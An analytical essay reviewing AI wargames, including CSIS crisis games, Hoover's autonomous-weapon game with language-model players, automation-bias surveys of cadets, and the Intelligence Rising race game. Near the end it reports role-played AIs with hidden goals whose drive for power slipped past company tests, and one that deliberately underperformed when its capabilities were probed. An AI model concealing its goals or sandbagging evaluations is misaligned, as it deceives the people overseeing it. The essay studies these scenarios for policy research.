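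Green learns much less from the patrol if Purple guesses its purpose and keeps the fighters on the ground. The patrol could also do harm if Purple mistakes it for the start of an attack. Some of the uninformed players warned of a similar risk, that Purple might notice the extra reconnaissance and feel pressed to deploy forces of its own to avoid appearing weaker. The uninformed players accepted this risk but tried to offset it by proposing mediation through a third country and moving some ships and aircraft away from Purple. They also wanted more diplomatic contact than the informed players did, and hoped that each side could learn how the other used AI.

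Purple's reactions were scripted, so the uninformed group could not learn anything about its AI by probing. In a real crisis, a successful probe might have made those players as well informed as the others by the third round, and a misunderstood one might have started the war sooner. The game shows that experienced people wanted to probe, but not whether probing was the right decision.

### Escalating to de-escalate

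The groups differed most clearly in the third round. Players in both groups considered Purple hostile and agreed that the two countries were now at war. The informed players chose limited strikes on Purple's military. They believed they were signaling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and they wanted to leave Purple a way to back down. The uninformed players chose a more aggressive conventional response, and CSIS reports that this difference was statistically significant.

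The uninformed players called their approach "escalating to de-escalate", meaning they would strike hard enough to convince Purple to stop. According to CSIS, they intended the extra force to make up for what they did not know about Purple's AI. They considered cyberattacks but preferred physical strikes, which they could carry out quickly and which Purple would be sure to see. An obvious signal may seem safer if Green does not know how Purple's software will interpret a subtle one.

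This reasoning assumes that Purple's leaders would recognise a heavy strike as an attempt to end the war. They might just as well see it as the start of a larger one, particularly if their own AI had learned to treat heavy strikes as preparation for an invasion. Players who don't know how Purple makes decisions have little reason to expect that a heavier strike will lead it to de-escalate.

The players' risk ratings do not fully explain their choices. The uninformed players chose heavier strikes but did not rate the risk of nuclear escalation significantly higher. In discussion, the informed players worried more about a limited nuclear attack. They may have chosen lighter strikes because knowing about Purple's AI led them to think about how it could contribute to nuclear escalation. This would differ from reassurance, and it could depend on what the estimate contained.

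### How strong the numbers are

CSIS's first-round percentages do not quite fit its description of the game. If 14 choices were 36% of one group's total and 23 were 60% of the other's, each group made 38 or 39 choices, for at most 78 in total. But 29 players picking three responses each would have made 87. At least nine choices are missing, as many as three players would have made, and CSIS does not explain why in the main text. Perhaps only 13 players in each group completed the round. If so, it matters who dropped out, because random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the players who leave one group are similar to those who leave the other.

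The gap in middle-strength responses is barely statistically significant. The test divides the gap between two percentages by the size of gap that chance would typically produce. Researchers usually treat a gap as significant if the result, called z, is above 1.96, which would happen less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. With 39 choices in each group, comparing 14 middle-strength responses with 23 gives a z of about 2.0. Comparing 10 of the mildest responses with 4 gives about 1.8, which is not significant. If one of the 23 choices had gone to another level, the first gap would not have been significant either.

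This test treats all the choices as independent, but each player made several. Someone who believed in probing might have picked two or three middle-strength responses, which would be weaker evidence than the same choices made by separate people. A modest correlation of 0.25 between one player's choices would reduce z from 2.0 to about 1.7. If players deliberately mixed mild responses with strong ones, the correlation could be negative, and the evidence would be somewhat stronger than it looks.

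Conversation within the rooms is a bigger problem. CSIS held two exercises, so each treatment probably had only one or two rooms. If one persuasive person in the uninformed group had talked three colleagues into changing one choice each to a level 3 response, that would account for three of the 23, and without them z would be 1.4. With so few rooms, nobody can separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of who was talking.

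The researchers could also compare the groups at any of the scale's six levels. Six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap even if the briefing made no difference. These comparisons are not independent, because choosing one level means not choosing another, but the risk of a chance finding remains. CSIS found no significant difference when it compared the overall strength of responses across the groups. The contrast between mild signalling and probing is therefore a promising idea to test in another experiment, but it is not yet an established result.

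The third-round result is stronger because it passed CSIS's own test, but it has a similar weakness. CSIS describes at least six comparisons between the groups, covering the kinds of pressure, their strength, the targets, the nuclear risk in two rounds and the final military response. Only the last showed a significant difference. The players' explanations make that difference more believable, since "escalating to de-escalate" is a coherent reason for using more force. But the explanations came from the same rooms where the players made their choices, so a persuasive speaker could have produced both.

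### Known, equal or ahead

CSIS also at one point describes Purple's AI in the informed group's treatment as "known and balanced", which suggests that these players were given an estimate that Purple's AI was about as good as Green's. If so, they knew that Purple was not ahead, while the uninformed players had to consider that it might be. The heavier strikes in the third round could then have come from fear of a superior rival rather than from ignorance itself.

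An invented example shows how the two could be confused. Suppose 30% of players would choose a heavy strike against a rival they knew to be equal, and 80% against one they knew to be ahead. Suppose also that half of the uninformed group assumes Purple is equal and half assumes it is ahead. About 55% of that group would then choose a heavy strike, nearly twice the 30% in the informed group. The whole difference would come from players' assumptions about the balance of power rather than from a response to uncertainty itself.

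Researchers could separate the two by telling some groups that Purple is behind, others that it is equal and others that it is ahead, while giving one group no estimate. They should also ask players in the last group how good they think Purple's AI is. If these players act as their guesses predict, intelligence about the balance is what matters. If they strike harder than even the players who know that Purple is ahead, uncertainty has an effect of its own. CSIS proposes testing different levels of AI, but more treatments would need many more than its 29 players.

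No group received a false estimate, so the experiment provides evidence about incomplete information but not about false beliefs. If CSIS had falsely told players that Purple's AI was as good as Green's, they would presumably have relied on mild signals, as the informed players did. If Purple's AI were too poor to notice those signals, Green would wrongly think it had made its position clear.

Green's second-strike capability may also have limited the effect of ignorance about Purple's AI. Players knew that Green would be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whatever that AI could do. They would have had more to fear from an unknown AI that might be able to find Green's submarines and missiles. The small differences in the CSIS games might therefore be much larger in a crisis where a country doubts that its nuclear forces would survive.

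### When knowledge makes players bolder

Schneider and colleagues found a different danger in their larger game about cyber weapons. Each of the 115 teams played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers varied two facts about nuclear command systems, which leaders use to control their nuclear weapons: whether a team had an exploit, or way of breaking into the rival's system, and whether it learned that its own system was vulnerable. Some teams were given one of these conditions, some both and some neither.

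The researchers compared three predictions: that uncertainty about technology might lead a state to strike first, that it might encourage restraint, and that the real danger might come from certainty. They found that fear of a cyber vulnerability did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with an exploit took the greatest risks, because they became overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

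This does not necessarily contradict the third round of the CSIS games, in which players who knew less struck harder, because the two studies gave players different kinds of knowledge and measured different outcomes. An estimate of a rival's AI informs players about what they face, while an exploit gives them a way to attack. CSIS found a difference in conventional strikes and none in perceived nuclear risk, while Schneider and colleagues looked at nuclear use, nuclear alerts and attacks on nuclear forces.

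The CSIS discussions contain a hint of the same danger. The informed players used less force in the third round, but because they knew more about Purple's AI, they considered attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders understand the crisis. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear-armed rival could trigger a nuclear launch if the rival has a fast, automated launch system like the Soviet "dead hand". Against such a rival, a limited strike on these systems could be more dangerous than a heavy strike on ships and aircraft.

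Schneider and colleagues also found overconfidence among teams that knew their own systems were vulnerable. Some gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or relied on automated launch, so they could still retaliate if an attack cut off their leaders. They were confident this would solve the problem, but it increased the danger of a launch no leader had intended.

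## When one's own AI may not work as believed

In the CSIS games, players knew too little about the rival's AI. Stanford University and its Hoover Institution ran a game in which the players' own ships carried an AI weapon that might not work as well in a crisis as it had in tests. *Human vs. Machine* reports how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, recommended using the weapon. Some teams read that it was highly accurate and others that it was often wrong, but their recommendations did not differ significantly.

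### An untested weapon in the Taiwan Strait

The players acted as senior American officials advising the president in 2026. The United States had promised Taiwan advanced missiles, China had rehearsed an invasion, and an American carrier group had sailed towards the Taiwan Strait. Small boats from China's maritime militia were manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships, and the militia had fired light weapons at a helicopter.

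The ships had a new AI system that could link all their defences, tell friend from foe and choose targets. It could fire by itself or wait for a person to decide. The crews were struggling to keep up with so many boats and aircraft. According to the briefing, letting the system fire by itself would make the defences 25 to 30% more effective, but nobody had used it in a crisis. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

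The researchers varied two facts about the system. In tests, it had judged threats correctly either 70 to 85% or 95 to 99% of the time. The crew either had mostly basic, computer-based training or was well trained on a system that had also undergone trials under high stress. Each team then recommended rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. The seven options included holding fire at all costs, letting the AI choose targets while a person fired, and letting the AI do both.

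In the second move, the president activated the system regardless of what each team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the AI-run defence network opened fire on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams then read that China was calling for calm and had withdrawn its boats, while others read that it was claiming control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan.

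Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training significantly affected the rules of engagement in the first move. China's behaviour changed the teams' responses in the second move.

### Why accuracy may not have mattered

Both accuracy figures may have been too low for automatic fire. Suppose the ships meet 300 boats, three of which are attacking. A crew working alone stops two of the attacks and fires on one harmless boat. The table compares this with a system that fires by itself and is equally accurate at identifying attackers and harmless boats. All the figures are invented, but the accuracies of 80% and 97% fall within the two ranges in the game.

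| Who decides to fire | Attacks stopped, out of 3 | Harmless boats hit, out of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 2 | 1 |
| System, 80% accurate | 2.4 | 59 |
| System, 97% accurate | 2.9 | 9 |
| System, 99.9% accurate | 3.0 | 0.3 |

A team that wanted to avoid escalation should refuse automatic fire at both 80% and 97% accuracy, because even at 99%, the top of the higher range, the system would hit three harmless boats. Teams could therefore have read the accuracy figure carefully and still made the same recommendation at either accuracy level. A single figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the system makes. If all its errors were missed attacks, for example, it would never fire on a harmless boat.

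Players who doubted that test results would hold in a crisis might also have given little weight to either figure.

The sample was also small, as in the CSIS games. If the teams were divided evenly, 24 teams saw each accuracy figure, and a standard test would miss a difference between 40% and 60% about seven times in ten. The sample was large enough to detect the effect of China's behaviour, but that treatment changed the whole situation, whereas the accuracy figure was one line in a long briefing.

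Like the CSIS games, this one gave no team false information. The misfire does not prove the higher accuracy figure wrong, because a system that is right 95 to 99% of the time would probably make several mistakes over hundreds of incidents.

### How many games there were

The Hoover archive holds the record of *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, a game by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas that ran from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024. Participants from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas also worked on *Human vs. Machine*, which used the same scenario during an overlapping period. These are therefore very likely the same sessions, and it would be wrong to count the archive's game as additional evidence beyond the 48 teams. The 107 experts in the early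 account of the Stanford game are also among the 214.

A session at George Mason University in December 2023 may overlap as well. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a customised version of a Stanford game, in which a human committee and a generative AI each handled a Taiwan crisis. Institute staff played China and responded to each separately. Having people choose China's moves avoids one weakness of a scripted opponent, but the session cannot count as independent confirmation of the Stanford results.

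*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a Vox article by a journalist who took part, describes a later session that Hoover ran in autumn 2025. Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played Chinese military leaders whose AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot, and none gave this up as the crisis worsened. The script still had the AI malfunction and kill American military personnel. The session had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the 95% figure influenced anyone, but it suggests that the reluctance to delegate was not limited to people playing Americans.

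### Language models in the same roles

The Stanford researchers also had language models play the game. One model simulated a whole team of six, usually including its discussion, in 80 games for each set-up. The models were 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to the models used in later games such as League and Dawson's.

GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions on the two menus, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets, as long as a person fired. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive model, and chose to fire at nearby Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 did. It chose that option in 17 more games per hundred when its instructions included the president's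 priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of the models, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. This is weak support for the human result, because the models were also insensitive to things that should have mattered. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. Team members also rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony".

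The researchers also measured whether teams behaved consistently. Human teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began with calming actions. But the scale counts keeping both targeting and firing under human control as aggressive, and in the second move it counts everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare humans with models.

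### Autonomy as a signal

A government may switch on an autonomous weapon to show resolve, whether or not it trusts the weapon's accuracy. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much their military systems could do without human approval. Greater autonomy can make a threat more credible because it leaves leaders less time to change their minds.

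*How AI could make wars go nuclear* recounts a similar thought experiment by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. In it, President Kennedy programs American warships to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet leaders who doubt his willingness to fight might still believe that the ships would fire. But Kennedy would have to rely on the machines to interpret an ambiguous incident as he would.

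In the RAND game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND's explanation is that machines in general are likely to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. In an invented example, Norland sets its ships' defences to fire automatically, as a warning to Velia. Velia's commanders cannot see a software setting, so they take the ships for an ordinary patrol and send two drones close to them. The defences destroy the drones within seconds. Velia believes Norland's government has decided to open fire, so it shells the ships. Norland's ministers think Velia understood the warning, so they mistake the shelling for a deliberate challenge.

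Norland wrongly treats the setting as only a message, when it also determines what the weapons do. Velia mistakes an automatic reaction for a political decision. Better sensors would not correct either belief, but a public announcement of the setting might have kept the drones away if Velia had believed it.

RAND also reports that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings come from one exploratory game with no comparison group, so they show that machine speed can cause unintended escalation but not how often. The risk probably varies between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that encourage escalation at machine speed if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear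 attack.

### Advice on a single aircraft

Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person is willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite good evidence for following it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

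Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation, possibly wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Each person did this ten times.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25% as these increased, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that automation bias will become less likely as experience grows, but the survey suggests that it may first become more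 likely as complete beginners learn a little.

Switching answers is an imperfect measure of bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. People with the most background may have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated responses to good advice from responses to bad advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The first two rows of the table cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

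| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. After these adjustments, the cadets were still less likely than the public to follow bad advice. They were also more sensitive to how well tested the adviser was. Across AI and human advisers, the cadets switched 8.5% of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6% for those still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same for both.

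The second row, in which both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, probably exaggerates their distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their total for the public is 1,592 rounds, and 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, would produce about 1,580 rounds with AI advice in all. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the near-equal figures cannot show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI.

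Military training may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice, but the comparison cannot establish that. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI. The cadets also volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They had not yet served as officers or commanded in a war.

### Why a survey and a team game can differ

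The cadets responded to a description of how thoroughly their AI adviser had been tested, while the Stanford teams did not respond measurably to a percentage. Accepting advice about one aircraft is also a smaller step than letting a system fire at everything it classifies as a threat. Someone could follow the AI's advice in every round of the survey and still refuse to let it fire, because firing, unlike accepting a recommendation, cannot be reversed.

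Survey participants worked alone and had only seconds to make their first identification. Members of a Stanford team could question one another, so someone might have objected when a player trusted a test score too much. Discussion can also spread an error if the most confident person in the room is wrong. The Stanford game cannot show which happened more often, because it had no players deciding alone. The survey also had more statistical power, since it produced thousands of answers, while a team of four or five experts produced one set of rules.

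Neither study covers an organisation that orders its staff to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, since an operator who follows bad instructions may not overestimate the system. They suggest testing such cases with teams in a laboratory. Training operators to question AI also helps little if they don't know that AI produced the information, as with the 2026 intelligence report on the Chinese cargo ship.

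### Trusting a weak system and distrusting a good one

In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

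In both cases the result was an attack on the wrong aircraft. Distrust can also lead a commander to refuse a useful system, who may then have to hire more staff or accept slower decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI-assisted system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting unit from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the invented example of the 300 boats, a captain who refuses the 99.9% accurate system lets one more attack through and hits slightly more harmless boats.

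Good performance can make a system harder to supervise. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the machine get hundreds of cases right has little practice in overruling it. The paper recommends better training, design and organisational procedures. Any such measure should be tested for both too much trust and too little, since training that only teaches suspicion could prevent another Patriot accident but make another Vincennes more likely.

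The Hoover games could not compare these harms. The weapon misfired regardless of its stated accuracy, and no team lost a ship because it had refused a system that worked. A better test would give two groups a system that is 99.9% accurate and two other groups a system that is 80% accurate. In each pair, one group would be told the true figure and the other the false one. The umpires would have to put the teams' rules of engagement into effect, applying the true error rate to both attackers and harmless boats. The teams would then see some of their mistakes during play, and the organisers could record how many a misinformed team saw before it stopped believing the briefing.

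## Games that follow a race to advanced AI over several years

The CSIS and Hoover games each followed a single crisis, and the AI in them already existed. In a race, governments and companies make decisions while the technology is still improving, and something they overlook one year can put them behind the next. Intelligence Rising, the game that TIME watched in Paris, covers about ten years of a race in an afternoon. It grew out of the role-play game that Avin and colleagues described. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators had also designed the game, and they worked partly from memory.

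Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The players form four teams: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an introductory slide deck for players, gives the game's length as four to six turns.

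Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power (hacking) and budget. It also has "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power.

| Stage of a turn | What a team does | What the other teams learn |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Makes promises, threats and deals | Whatever the team chooses to tell them |
| Policy | Chooses two actions of any kind, at least one of them public | The public actions, once every team has committed |
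| Research | Assigns all its talent to projects, openly or in secret | The open projects |
| Results | Hears from the facilitator how its moves turned out | The results of public moves, since the facilitator settles secret ones in private |

Research follows a technology tree with four levels, and progress along it brings rewards. For example, a first-level language model attracts talent and lets its owner build a text-completion product that earns money or a propaganda tool that adds soft power. Many applications also cause problems, such as unemployment or disinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. The top level contains AGI and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together could do much the same work as AGI. "Transformative AI" here means either one.

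A team wins by safely developing transformative AI or by keeping one of its four scores three points above every rival's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

The facilitator settles most actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. An action that needs only one success works 56% of the time with two dice and 80% with four.

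Dice rolls also determine whether a transformative AI is safe. Safety research improves the odds, though facilitators handled the details differently. If several teams deploy in the same turn, which often happened at the end of a game, each rolls separately and a single failure causes a bad ending for everyone. If each team has an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all the systems are safe is 64% with two teams and 51% with three. Even a careful team therefore depends on its rivals being careful, as in the variant of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which the loser of the race can also cause a disaster.

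### Governments a step behind

In most games, companies developed new AI faster than governments could deal with its effects. Some government players were still working on disinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons when companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing transformative AI. In one example, global stability began at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

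Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an information asymmetry, in which states keep catching up with the last generation of technology. They designed the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight, which means the lag comes largely from the rules. But the players were responsible for failing to adapt to it. New products caused new problems several times in each game, so government teams had plenty of warning, yet most of their policies addressed the previous problem. Some teams acted firmly on safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

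More information might not have helped these teams much, because they also had few chances to act on it. A government has two policy actions for every two years of game time, and the American team faces an election every second turn. The facilitator considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, then rolls dice to decide the election. American players sometimes used their actions to try to win it. If the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often dropped earlier agreements, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. The rules set the timing of elections, but a new president's behavior depended on how the players imagined the role, and their portrayals varied a great deal.

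The game's rapid technological progress also favours the companies. In 2019 and 2020 the designers set a pace faster than their own median forecasts, and were surprised when it proved closer than those forecasts to what happened over the next few years. This makes the companies' lead in the game more believable, but it is not evidence of how a real government would respond.

Players found some warnings hard to believe, and often objected to a storyline in which one company became rich enough to control the future, although a team can win the game through its budget alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the players may have been right about how markets work, but note that the East India Company had comparable dominance in the 1700s, so players may have dismissed the idea because it was unfamiliar.

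### What companies said about safety

Company players spent a good deal of their negotiating time telling governments, including the rival one, how important AI safety was. Those aiming for transformative AI then put most of their talent into making AI more capable. They either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments and competitors to pay for it. The facilitators give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, and continuing to advance it in secret.

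The rules encourage this. A company has limited talent, so any it assigns to safety cannot speed up its own progress, while published safety research also helps its rivals. Suppose two companies have six units of talent each, and safety research needs three units in total. If one company provides all three, it has three left for the race and its rival has six. If each unit earns one die and one success is enough for a breakthrough, the company that did the safety research has a 70% chance of a breakthrough that turn and its rival has a 91% chance. Each company would therefore rather the other did the safety research, even though both would benefit from it.

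A company can hide the difference between its promises and its plans by keeping its research secret. A government can learn little from these promises, because a careless company can make the same ones as a careful company. Government teams could have used audits to find out where the talent was going, but they seldom made audits a priority, so their ignorance was partly a choice.

American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. No rule or instruction required this, and it probably reflects how the players, who were mostly from Europe and the United States, imagine Chinese companies. The rules did make it harder for the American government to take over a company, because the facilitator required an extra check to represent opposition in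 Congress or a challenge in court.

Teams could also be ignorant about safety without anyone deceiving them. Some kept their safety research secret because publishing it might have revealed how to make AI more capable. Others overlooked published research, or lacked the time or skill to adapt it to their own systems. A team near the end of the game might therefore know little about how safe its rival's system was likely to be.

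In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. The facilitators acknowledge that this may have reflected the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. The other teams would also have had difficulty telling which it was.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend laws that would require AI companies to be open at least with government officials, and want governments to employ enough technical staff to form their own view. They also conclude that information alone is not enough and that incentives have to change. The games support this conclusion more strongly than the recommendations, because many players who understood the dangers of AI still cut corners when playing a company.

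### Why teams did not wait

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the choice to delay. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players were already worried about the danger before they played, so ignorance of it doesn't explain this well.

An invented example shows how the rules discourage waiting. Alphabet has a system with a 60% chance of being safe, and another turn of research would raise this to 90%. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will win in the meantime, waiting gives Alphabet a 45% chance of winning, so it does better by deploying immediately. It should wait only if the rival's chance is below one in three. On the last turn, waiting gives Alphabet no chance of winning, so a team that cares only about winning should deploy even if its system is 90%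 likely to cause a disaster.

Players who think a disaster is much worse than a game without a winner should hold back on the last turn if nobody else can deploy, but the rules don't reward that ending. A member of the American team in one online game later wished the teams could have aimed for a shared victory. Real governments have no last turn after which nothing counts, so the game probably makes reckless deployment look more tempting than it would be for them.

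The games show that players who know about the danger of unsafe AI will take that risk when the win conditions reward the first team to deploy safely. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project "validates" growing alarm that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe AI. The finding doesn't support so strong a claim, because the designers were already concerned about races and wrote the win conditions themselves.

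Teams were more cautious when nobody else was about to win. In some games they paused to check the safety of transformative AI before it was within reach, and the facilitators associate these pauses with better endings. In the same online game, the Chinese team spent years validating its system before full deployment, which seems to be an exception to the facilitators' rule. It had already defeated its rivals by then, so the delay did not put it at a disadvantage.

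Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and cheating was common in those that did. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to break the agreement. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little effort into verification. At least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheats. Sytsma and Moon's model predicts this, because in the model the risk of detection deters cheating less as AGI gets closer. But the facilitator's question may also encourage cheating by suggesting it to players who had not considered it.

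### Falling behind

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. Attackers sometimes learned of the leader's progress from published research or spying, and in those cases they were right about who was ahead. But they did not know what the leader would do with its advantage, and without a treaty protecting their independence, they could see its victory as a threat to their existence. The rules reinforced this fear, because a rival that deployed the technology safely won the game.

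The facilitators noticed that building up military forces could cause less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams can see an army grow, while a rival can accumulate cyber power through secret actions. Players also seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than an armed attack. The win condition may also contribute, since a team that secretly gains a three-point lead in cyber power is only one turn from victory.

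Teams that were ahead could be wrong about how safe their lead was. Rivals very often stole the weights of a team's AI model (the numbers that training produces) or the secrets of how it was made. Many victims learned only near the end of the game that years of successful work might be wasted. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence, but an attack could still succeed on a roll of the dice.

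In the online game that China won, the American team acted on several mistaken beliefs. The Chinese team started with a one-point lead in cyber power and secretly added to it from the first turn, because it had read the win conditions. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research into more capable AI. It thought this would halt progress, but companies that no player represented had not signed and continued their work. The Americans also signed in a hurry, without noticing that the Chinese team had removed a line from an early draft that committed China to giving up a point of cyber power and not hacking anyone.

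When China looked likely to win the game through its cyber lead, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet used the opportunity to work publicly on human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. Its player had wanted to keep the work secret but did not understand the rules for secret actions. China hacked the company and attacked its headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

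China's information about Alphabet was accurate, and the technology tree showed every player what the research would lead to. The Chinese player remarked afterwards that real politicians would not find it so obvious that a company was building an AI that would take over the world. The rules had removed much of the uncertainty that might make a government hesitate, or attack a company that was not close to AGI. The American team could have obtained the facts it lacked by rereading the draft or asking which companies the agreement covered, but the rules gave it only minutes to make decisions that represented two years.

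Using force did not help the attackers make AI safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers or put them out of work, wiped out safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. This set back American companies, but such disruptions generally slowed AI progress without stopping it.

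### Tsunami and life with AGI

Intelligence Rising ends soon after a team deploys transformative AI, so its players do not have to deal with the consequences. Tsunami, described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), has a wider scope. It explores how national leaders make decisions as they develop AGI and introduce it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges. It focuses on how AGI changes relations between states. RAND presents the game as a way to begin exploring those relations, and draws lessons from it about both game design and the behaviour of nations.

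If a game continues after AGI arrives, a government also needs to know how well its rival can use AGI and how much it depends on it. Suppose Velia builds AGI first but its ministries and army take years to learn to use it. Norland may know exactly what the system can do in a laboratory and still greatly overestimate Velia's power. Or Velia may come to rely on AGI so heavily that a failure would paralyse the country, and have good reason to hide this. Neither kind of ignorance affects the result of a game that ends when somebody deploys AGI safely.

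### An AI with goals of its own

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, runs the exercise in which Adler played the AI. Others at his table played the American president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. In other runs, people have also played AI companies, China and Europe. Each half-hour round covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable.

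The AI's player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes good ones, dangerous ones and mixtures of the two. The other players have to judge the AI from its behaviour, and they can trust it too much or too little. The American companies whose tests missed an AI's drive for power trusted it too much. In another game, according to a second-hand account, people wrongly assumed that the Western countries' AI was dangerous. It had good goals, but whenever people tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. After the game, its player claimed to have been ensuring a smooth transition.

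Two runs of the exercise show how much the decision to slow down depended on the briefing. In the first, the American government was more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China proposed different terms, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China because they were afraid to oppose the United States. China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, since otherwise the Americans would probably win the race. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

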